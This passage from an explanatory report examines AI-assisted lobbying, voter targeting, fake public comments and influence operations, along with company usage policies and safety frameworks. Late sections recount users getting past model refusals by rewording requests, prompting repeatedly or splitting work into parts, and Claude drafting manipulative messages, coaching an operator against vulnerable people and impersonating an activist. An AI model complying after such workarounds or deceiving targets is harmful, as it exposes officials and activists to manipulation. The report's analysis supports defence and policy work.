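A lawful use can still break the rules of the company that supplies the model. OpenAI is the strictest of the three companies on politics. Its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, ban political campaigning and lobbying, manipulating or deceiving people, exploiting their vulnerabilities, and classifying individuals by their social behavior or personal traits.

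OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* explain the campaigning ban in more detail. A campaign may use the company's tools to summarize polls, write internal briefings, and draft a speech for a person to give. It may not use them to mass-produce messages, run a chatbot for voters, or decide which voter gets which message. The ban covers individually tailored messages even if a person reviews each one.

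The page doesn't define lobbying, so an advisor that predicts which legislators are undecided could count as permitted research or as forbidden lobbying. A company that depends on such a system should ask OpenAI in writing which it is.

Anthropic, by contrast, has loosened its rules. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), it ended its blanket ban on lobbying and campaign content. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on November 12, 2026, the company also dropped its blanket ban on targeting voters with personalized messages.

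Anthropic now concentrates on deception. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. The new policy puts the rules against this in one section. The *Usage Policy* bars users from hiding who is sponsoring a message meant to influence "public opinion, officials, or other decision-makers". A drug company that secretly runs a patients' group would break this rule even if everything the group told the commissioner was true.

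The policy also bans products that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior by impairing their decisions. The wording resembles the AI Act's but omits the condition of significant harm. The buyer who timed an offer for a manager's worst day might therefore break Anthropic's rules without breaking the Act. If the software inferred the manager's distress from his emails, it would probably also break Anthropic's ban on inferring emotions, which has exceptions only for medical and safety purposes.

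Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans deceptive actions, impersonation meant to deceive, and misleading claims about democratic processes. It has no rule specifically on lobbying or political profiling.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a legislator's vote for internal planning | Unclear | Allowed, short of tracking someone without consent | Allowed, short of tracking someone without consent |
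| Sending truthful messages tailored to each voter | Banned | No blanket ban | No specific rule |
| Hiding who paid for a message to an official | Banned as deception | Explicitly banned | Banned if the aim is to deceive |
| Using a delegate that doesn't reveal it is an AI | No explicit rule, apart from the bans on deceit and impersonation | Banned if the other side counts as an external user | Banned if it claims to be human in order to deceive |

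All three companies can make exceptions. Anthropic, for example, may agree on different restrictions with some government customers. Each company's rules also bind only people who use its products. A campaign blocked by OpenAI could download an open model, train it to be more persuasive and run it on its own computers.

### Manipulation as a dangerous capability

Usage policies restrict what customers do with a model. AI companies also have safety frameworks, which set out when a model is capable enough to need extra safeguards before release. In these frameworks, the companies treat manipulation much more tentatively than weapons or cyberattacks.

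OpenAI removed persuasion from its main safety framework in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would instead handle persuasion through its limits on political use, rules for model behavior, and misuse investigations. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI no longer seemed to regard persuasion as a core risk.

The subject has since returned in a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly because of European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference and influence operations, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for weapons and cyberattacks but has set none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

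Monitoring could well reveal a customer running a thousand fake accounts, but it is much less likely to reveal an advisor helping one company exploit one official's fears, because the company's requests would look like ordinary business research.

Google has gone further and set a threshold for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes it among the misuse risks for which a model can reach a "critical capability level". A model reaches that level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", according to the definition quoted in Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026). Google labels this threshold exploratory too.

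Before first releasing a new frontier model, Google tests how close the model is to each threshold. If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google must judge that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to the public. In making that judgment, Google may consider whether other companies already offer similar models with few safeguards. To test for manipulation, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned people to a model that was told to steer them, a model that wasn't, or no AI, then measured changes in their attitudes and behavior.

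It is hard to tell whether today's models would meet the definition. AI changed opinions substantially in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, but most of the effect wore off within months, and the definition also requires a change in behavior. Anthropic's framework, at least in its versions up to 2025, had thresholds for weapons and for AI that does AI research but none for persuasion.

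These thresholds are of little use to a buyer judging a particular advisor, because they concern severe harm on a large scale. OpenAI's examples are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A system could wear down every supplier it negotiates with and still cause far less harm than that.

### Advice that leads to a truthful message

In the last section's rail line example, a company sent an official a letter with only the two true facts that suited her fear of accidents. Suppose she works for the US government, an AI advisor inferred the fear from her public speeches and recommended those two facts, and a lobbyist signed the letter. This generally isn't fraud, and the European rules don't apply. The company may have to report that it lobbied, but not that it used an AI or profiled the official. OpenAI's ban on lobbying probably covers the letter, but the company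 could use another supplier's AI.

There are good reasons not to regulate such advice. Lobbyists have always studied officials, and a law that made them reveal their reasoning would burden the constitutional right to petition the government. It might also hurt small groups, which can use AI to prepare arguments they could never have afforded from a lobbying firm. A rule that required people to disclose any use of AI would soon be useless, because nearly every letter would carry the same notice.

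The main argument for disclosure is that the official can't correct for a selection she doesn't know about. The public also has a stake in her decision but can't see what influenced it. Lobbying laws already require companies to reveal who pays for access to officials, and it would be a fairly small extension to ask whether they also profile those officials.

Such a rule could require a company to state in its lobbying report that it had used software to profile individual officials, without making it reveal the profiles or its strategy. Lawmakers could also count work done by AI toward the 20% threshold, so that consultants couldn't avoid registering by automating their preparation. The case for disclosure is weaker in a private negotiation, where both sides expect to be studied and either can get its own advisor.

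Enforcement would be difficult because a truthful letter doesn't show how its author chose the facts. An investigator would need the advisor's records, including what it inferred about the official and which facts it recommended leaving out. Companies have little reason to keep such records unless a law or contract requires it.

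## Recognizing misuse and protecting the people targeted

A letter based on a secret profile looks like any other letter, so the public learns about misuse mostly from leaks and from AI companies that investigate their own customers. This evidence often shows in detail what somebody built, but it shows less clearly whether they used it and rarely shows that they changed anyone's decision.

### The GoLaxy documents

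In April 2025, Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University received a link to 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese AI company. He and his colleague Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin, found that GoLaxy had built profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* reports that the company also appeared to be tracking journalists and thousands of right-wing influencers. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes the 117 members as Republicans, which Defense One's account doesn't mention.

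The documents describe a system that collects social media posts in bulk, builds psychological profiles, and uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to run fake accounts. Each account can be designed for a single target and adapt as the conversation goes on.

The evidence that GoLaxy used the system concerns campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* says the company "apparently deployed" them to shape opinion and suppress dissent. According to Defense One, The New York Times confirmed the efforts with current and former US officials. The public evidence shows that GoLaxy profiled the American lawmakers, but not that it approached any of them or changed a vote.

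GoLaxy denied the findings and told the Times that its products mainly use open-source data and that it doesn't specially collect data targeting US officials. This only partly answers the findings, because anyone can build a detailed profile of a legislator from public speeches and posts. After the Times asked for comment, parts of the company's website disappeared, including a section on its government relationships. The deletions suggest that GoLaxy wanted to play down those relationships, but they don't show that its campaigns worked.

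GoLaxy had pitched its tools to senior Chinese police and security officials, so some of the documents may contain exaggerated claims, as Cambridge Analytica's marketing did. *The GoLaxy Documents*, by Goldstein and Benson, makes the archive public, so other researchers can check their interpretation.

The lack of evidence that GoLaxy influenced anyone in the United States is only weak evidence that it didn't, because American officials were poorly placed to measure any effect. Under President Biden, intelligence officials said they couldn't assess how well foreign influence campaigns worked because they would have had to comb through Americans' social media posts. The Trump administration has since largely dismantled the offices that tracked such campaigns.

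### Officials in the AI companies' threat reports

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, and they publish some of the worst cases. Most of the cases below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). The account of the Russian campaign comes from OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which Antoniuk (2026) covered in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* and Lautman (2026) covered in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*.

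| Case | What the users built | What they are known to have used | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on UN investigators who had criticized the country | About 300 fake social media accounts | None confirmed |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Voter targeting for all 222 constituencies, and false dossiers on an opposition politician | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | No sign that it reached real communities |
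| Fake consulting firm, probably run from China | Flattering job offers to US state officials | Unknown, since OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone sent them | No evidence of replies |
| Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister | A plan that included emails to politicians from invented foreign residents | Memes and hashtags | Almost no engagement |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Forged government documents and regularly updated data on opposition politicians | Daily broadcasts on a local radio station | Reached a real audience, with an unknown effect on opinion |
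| Russian campaign in Latin America | A fake research center and forged leaks | Both, along with impersonation of officials | Fact-checks, official denials, and schools tricked into holding events |

The schools are the clearest example of a campaign changing how institutions acted, and simple impersonation seems to have been enough. The research center hired local people who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the Russian campaign and an Iranian one closely resembled operations from before AI, and that AI made some of the work easier.

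Anthropic's report on the Emirati case is inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. The user wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, without mentioning the Emirates. The report's overview says it was delivered at a live session, but the case study says Anthropic can't confirm that it reached its intended audience. The safest reading is that the testimony was written but isn't known to have been used.

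Both companies rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads. The Malaysian platform scored 2. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that the October campaigns scored 4 and 5. The scale suits propaganda better than strategic advice. A false briefing could change one commissioner's mind without spreading, so it would score low unless investigators found out about the decision.

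The closest case to a malicious strategic advisor in these reports is an operation that targeted Uyghurs in Syria. An operator aligned with the Chinese government, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to identify people who were under financial stress or separated from their families. Claude scored how approachable they were, drafted messages in Syrian dialect and advised the operator during live conversations. Anthropic describes recruitment attempts but no confirmed recruits.

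In another case, a group linked to an Iranian opposition movement had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then talk to his contacts as if it were him. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realize it wasn't him. An impersonator only needs to get the style right, so a persona can do harm even if it can't predict what its subject would decide.

These are the cases that the companies caught and chose to publish, so they can't show how common such misuse is.

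### Anthropic and the activists who oppose it

Companies also have reasons to predict what their critics will do. On September 9, 2026, Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. He relied on job postings and a 2025 podcast interview with two Anthropic security managers. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment.

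One of the managers described a protest whose organizers had moved up the start time. Samdesk, a company that Anthropic pays to detect risks, gave about an hour's warning, and the security team took an executive into a hotel by a service entrance. A job posting from August lists "activism" among the threats that an intelligence specialist would track, alongside terrorism and crime. In July, Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that it follows "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early.

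AI executives face real danger. The Good Lobby's *Anthropic Is Profiling the Activists Trying to Stop AI* (2026), which criticizes the monitoring, notes that someone tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive. A man also entered Anthropic's lobby and warned that an executive would be killed.

Boguslaw's evidence shows that Anthropic watches for protests and, by its own account, tracks some individuals. He calls this a "pre-crime" approach, but the managers spoke of predicting and preventing threats. The report contains no evidence that Anthropic uses Claude for the monitoring or tries to change activists' minds or disrupt their campaigns.

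Still, a peaceful critic can't tell from a job posting what would make them a person of interest. Anthropic forbids its customers to use Claude to build dossiers on activists, so people can reasonably ask what rules its own security team follows. The most important rule would be about whether the company's lobbyists can see the team's files. Knowing when a protest will start helps the team protect an executive, but if the files also showed which activists disagree with each other, lobbyists could use that to defeat them politically.

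### Invented members of the public

The largest known case of fabricated public comments involved no modern AI. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign for the repeal, funded by the broadband industry, produced about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. Among the fake comments against it, a 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million under invented names, and another 1.6 million came from other made-up identities.

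The commission repealed the rules that December. The fake comments probably didn't cause the repeal, since they were split almost evenly for and against it and the commission had proposed it before most of them arrived. Three companies that had supplied fake comments later agreed to pay more than $4 million in penalties.

In a 2019 experiment, Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's proposed changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance program, and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all comments received. People he asked to tell them apart from human comments did no better than guessing. Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

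In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air quality agency narrowly rejected rules meant to reduce pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times later reported that opponents had sent the agency more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, an AI-powered advocacy platform. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written to the agency. Their replies don't show how many of the comments were unauthorized, or whether the board would have voted differently without them.

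Foreign governments may try the same thing. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centers were raising electricity prices. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond those accounts. OpenAI needs data centers, so it has an interest in this debate. The campaign exploited concerns that the public already had, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the fake complaints don't make those concerns less valid.

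### How strong the evidence is for wider risks

In Project Deal, people whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair. This is the best evidence that a richer party could gain an advantage without the other side noticing. The same may well happen in larger transactions, but nobody has tested it with contracts or lobbying. If good models become cheap enough, small suppliers may be able to close much of the gap.

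There is strong evidence that officials receive fake public comments, but little evidence that these comments change their decisions. Fake comments can still do harm if agencies start to discount real ones as well.

The risks of both sides using one supplier's model are mostly theoretical. The supplier could hold both sides' private limits, and neither side could easily detect a leak or a biased model. The two advisors could also miss the same things, such as a term that both sides want, which the models in Li and colleagues' simulated negotiations often overlooked. A buyer who knows which model the seller uses could also run it with a guess at the seller's instructions to see what it recommends, though nobody seems to have tested how well this works.

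The evidence is weakest for the claim that AI will give one faction a lasting advantage. In experiments, most of the effect of AI persuasion wore off within months, and rival factions can usually buy similar tools. Surveillance seems a more likely route to such an advantage than persuasion, because a government that can frighten its opponents into silence doesn't have to convince them. Anthropic found that a single consultant for Mali's security authorities had used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) lists politicians among the people who are easier to spy on with more powerful models.

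The user in the Takaichi case was linked to Chinese law enforcement and claimed that harassment had led some dissidents to post less or give up entirely. OpenAI takes these claims seriously but couldn't confirm all of them. Governments silenced opponents long before AI, so these cases show that doing so takes less effort with AI, but they don't show that AI helps governments hold power longer.

### Checking who is commenting

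An agency can ask each commenter to confirm an email address or pass a test that blocks simple bots. These checks would have stopped some of the fake comments in 2017, but anyone can create email addresses in bulk. Checking only that a name and address belong to a real person would have missed the millions of comments that used real people's details.

Contacting commenters works better, and an agency needs to contact only a few. If one comment in ten uses a name without permission, a random sample of 30 has only about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of including none of them. The California agency's small sample was enough to reveal a problem. But the method depends on people replying, and those who never sent a comment may ignore an email asking about it.

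Identity verification can't detect when a real person willingly signs a comment that a company's AI wrote. That isn't necessarily a flaw, because people have always signed form letters. Strict identity checks could also discourage an employee who wants to report a safety problem anonymously.

An agency can limit the damage by not treating comments as votes. Staff can check a new fact about how a furnace rule would affect renters, regardless of who submitted it. A random survey would measure how many people support the rule far better than the comments would. Staff would still have 20,000 comments to read, although AI can help group the ones that make the same argument.

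### What to record and what to hold back

Officials can log the date, sponsor and main factual claims of each contact. If five supposedly independent groups make the same unusual claim in the same week, someone reading the log can notice and ask who is behind the groups. This might expose a front organization like the one in the Emirati case, but no study has tested how often it would.

A log of contacts wouldn't include influence that reaches an official without anyone contacting her. The Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed in October used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, and an official could read one without knowing that anyone had tried to reach her. A log also wouldn't show that a lobbyist had used a profile to choose a truthful argument. If the agency publishes its log, other lobbyists could use it to build better profiles.

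Officials can't hide much of what goes into a profile, because the public needs to know what they think. A central banker, for example, has to keep making speeches even though someone could use them to build a persona. Staff can more reasonably keep quiet about who is exhausted, short of money or looking for another job.

Officials can also learn to recognize suspicious approaches. The fake consulting firm praised officials' public service, offered generous pay for vaguely described work, and quickly tried to move the conversation to a video call on another service. OpenAI notes that genuine recruiters usually give a verifiable job title and employer. This training protects against crude approaches, but not against a well-informed lobbyist with a real employer and a good argument.

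Negotiators should be more selective about what they hide, since sharing priorities can help both sides. A company can tell a supplier that delivery matters more than price without saying how much it would pay. If it uses a delegate, it should check that the delegate's messages don't reveal its target price. Hua and colleagues found that their untrained model's messages often did this.

Silence can't stop an opponent from learning from a company's offers. Bluffing can, but it has costs of its own.

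### Giving the weaker side an advisor

A small supplier or a local council could use its own AI advisor to check claims, suggest alternatives and notice when a counterpart is taking more than it gives. A legislature could provide one to every member's office, which would help offices that lack the staff to check a lobbyist's briefing.

Project Deal shows that having an AI isn't enough if the other side has a better one. A public body that provides an advisor would need to compare it regularly with the ones that large companies use. No experiment has tested whether giving an advisor to only the weaker side closes the gap between the two sides. A chamber of commerce could run such an experiment among its small-business members.

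An advisor can't improve its principal's best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). A supplier with only one customer will still have to accept most of that customer's demands, however well the supplier understands the situation. The advisor might also agree too readily with its principal's existing plans, as GPT-5.5 tended to do in the donation experiment.

### Independent audits

An auditor can test an advisor in ways that the people it targets can't. For example, the auditor could give it two versions of the same case, one of which mentions that an official was recently bereaved, and compare its advice. If it recommends calling her that week only when the bereavement is mentioned, the system exploits vulnerabilities, even if its supplier's policy prohibits this.

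A clean audit result covers only the version and instructions that the auditor tested. A customer can afterward add its own instructions, connect the system to private data, or combine it with another model, so the auditor also needs records of how the customer used the system. These can be hard to reconstruct, as the British regulator found with Cambridge Analytica.

An audit commissioned by the supplier is also weaker because the supplier chooses the auditor and may choose what the auditor sees. A government agency that buys an advisor can use the contract to give itself the right to inspect the records, but the people a private company targets usually have no such right.

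### What AI companies can catch

The threat reports are the best test of this defense so far, and the results are mixed. In the Central African case, Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the user switched to anonymous sources. In the Malaysian case, the user negotiated milder wording after refusals and kept building. Claude at first refused to write a report for a Chinese police project, but after further prompting it produced guidance naming ten private citizens to target for "control." Anthropic acknowledges that in a related case, Claude complied over many sessions without intervention.

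ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, but a few weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. Someone had apparently carried it out without ChatGPT. The user also claimed that colleagues were using Chinese models on their own computers, where OpenAI can't see their use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people may use different models at different stages of the same operation.

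A company that reviews each request separately can miss a campaign split into innocent-looking parts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes looking for patterns of behavior rather than isolated requests. Sharing information also helps. Anthropic found a fake grassroots campaign in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI, and the Central African operation after a tip from outside researchers.

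Monitoring will give the least protection to people targeted by a careful private advisor. Closer monitoring might catch more of these cases, but it would also let AI companies read more of what their customers write about politics. Boguslaw describes a case reported by The San Francisco Standard, in which a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights." Anthropic reported him to the police but refused to show them the messages, citing its own policy. The man told the newspaper that he had been joking.

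A company may have good reason to report a threat like that even if it turns out to be a joke. But Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes a legal expert who warns that as AI companies become more hated, they will feel more pressure to report people who shouldn't be targeted. An outside body could check a sample of the cases a company reports and of those it decides not to report, so that customers don't have to trust the company to judge threats against itself.
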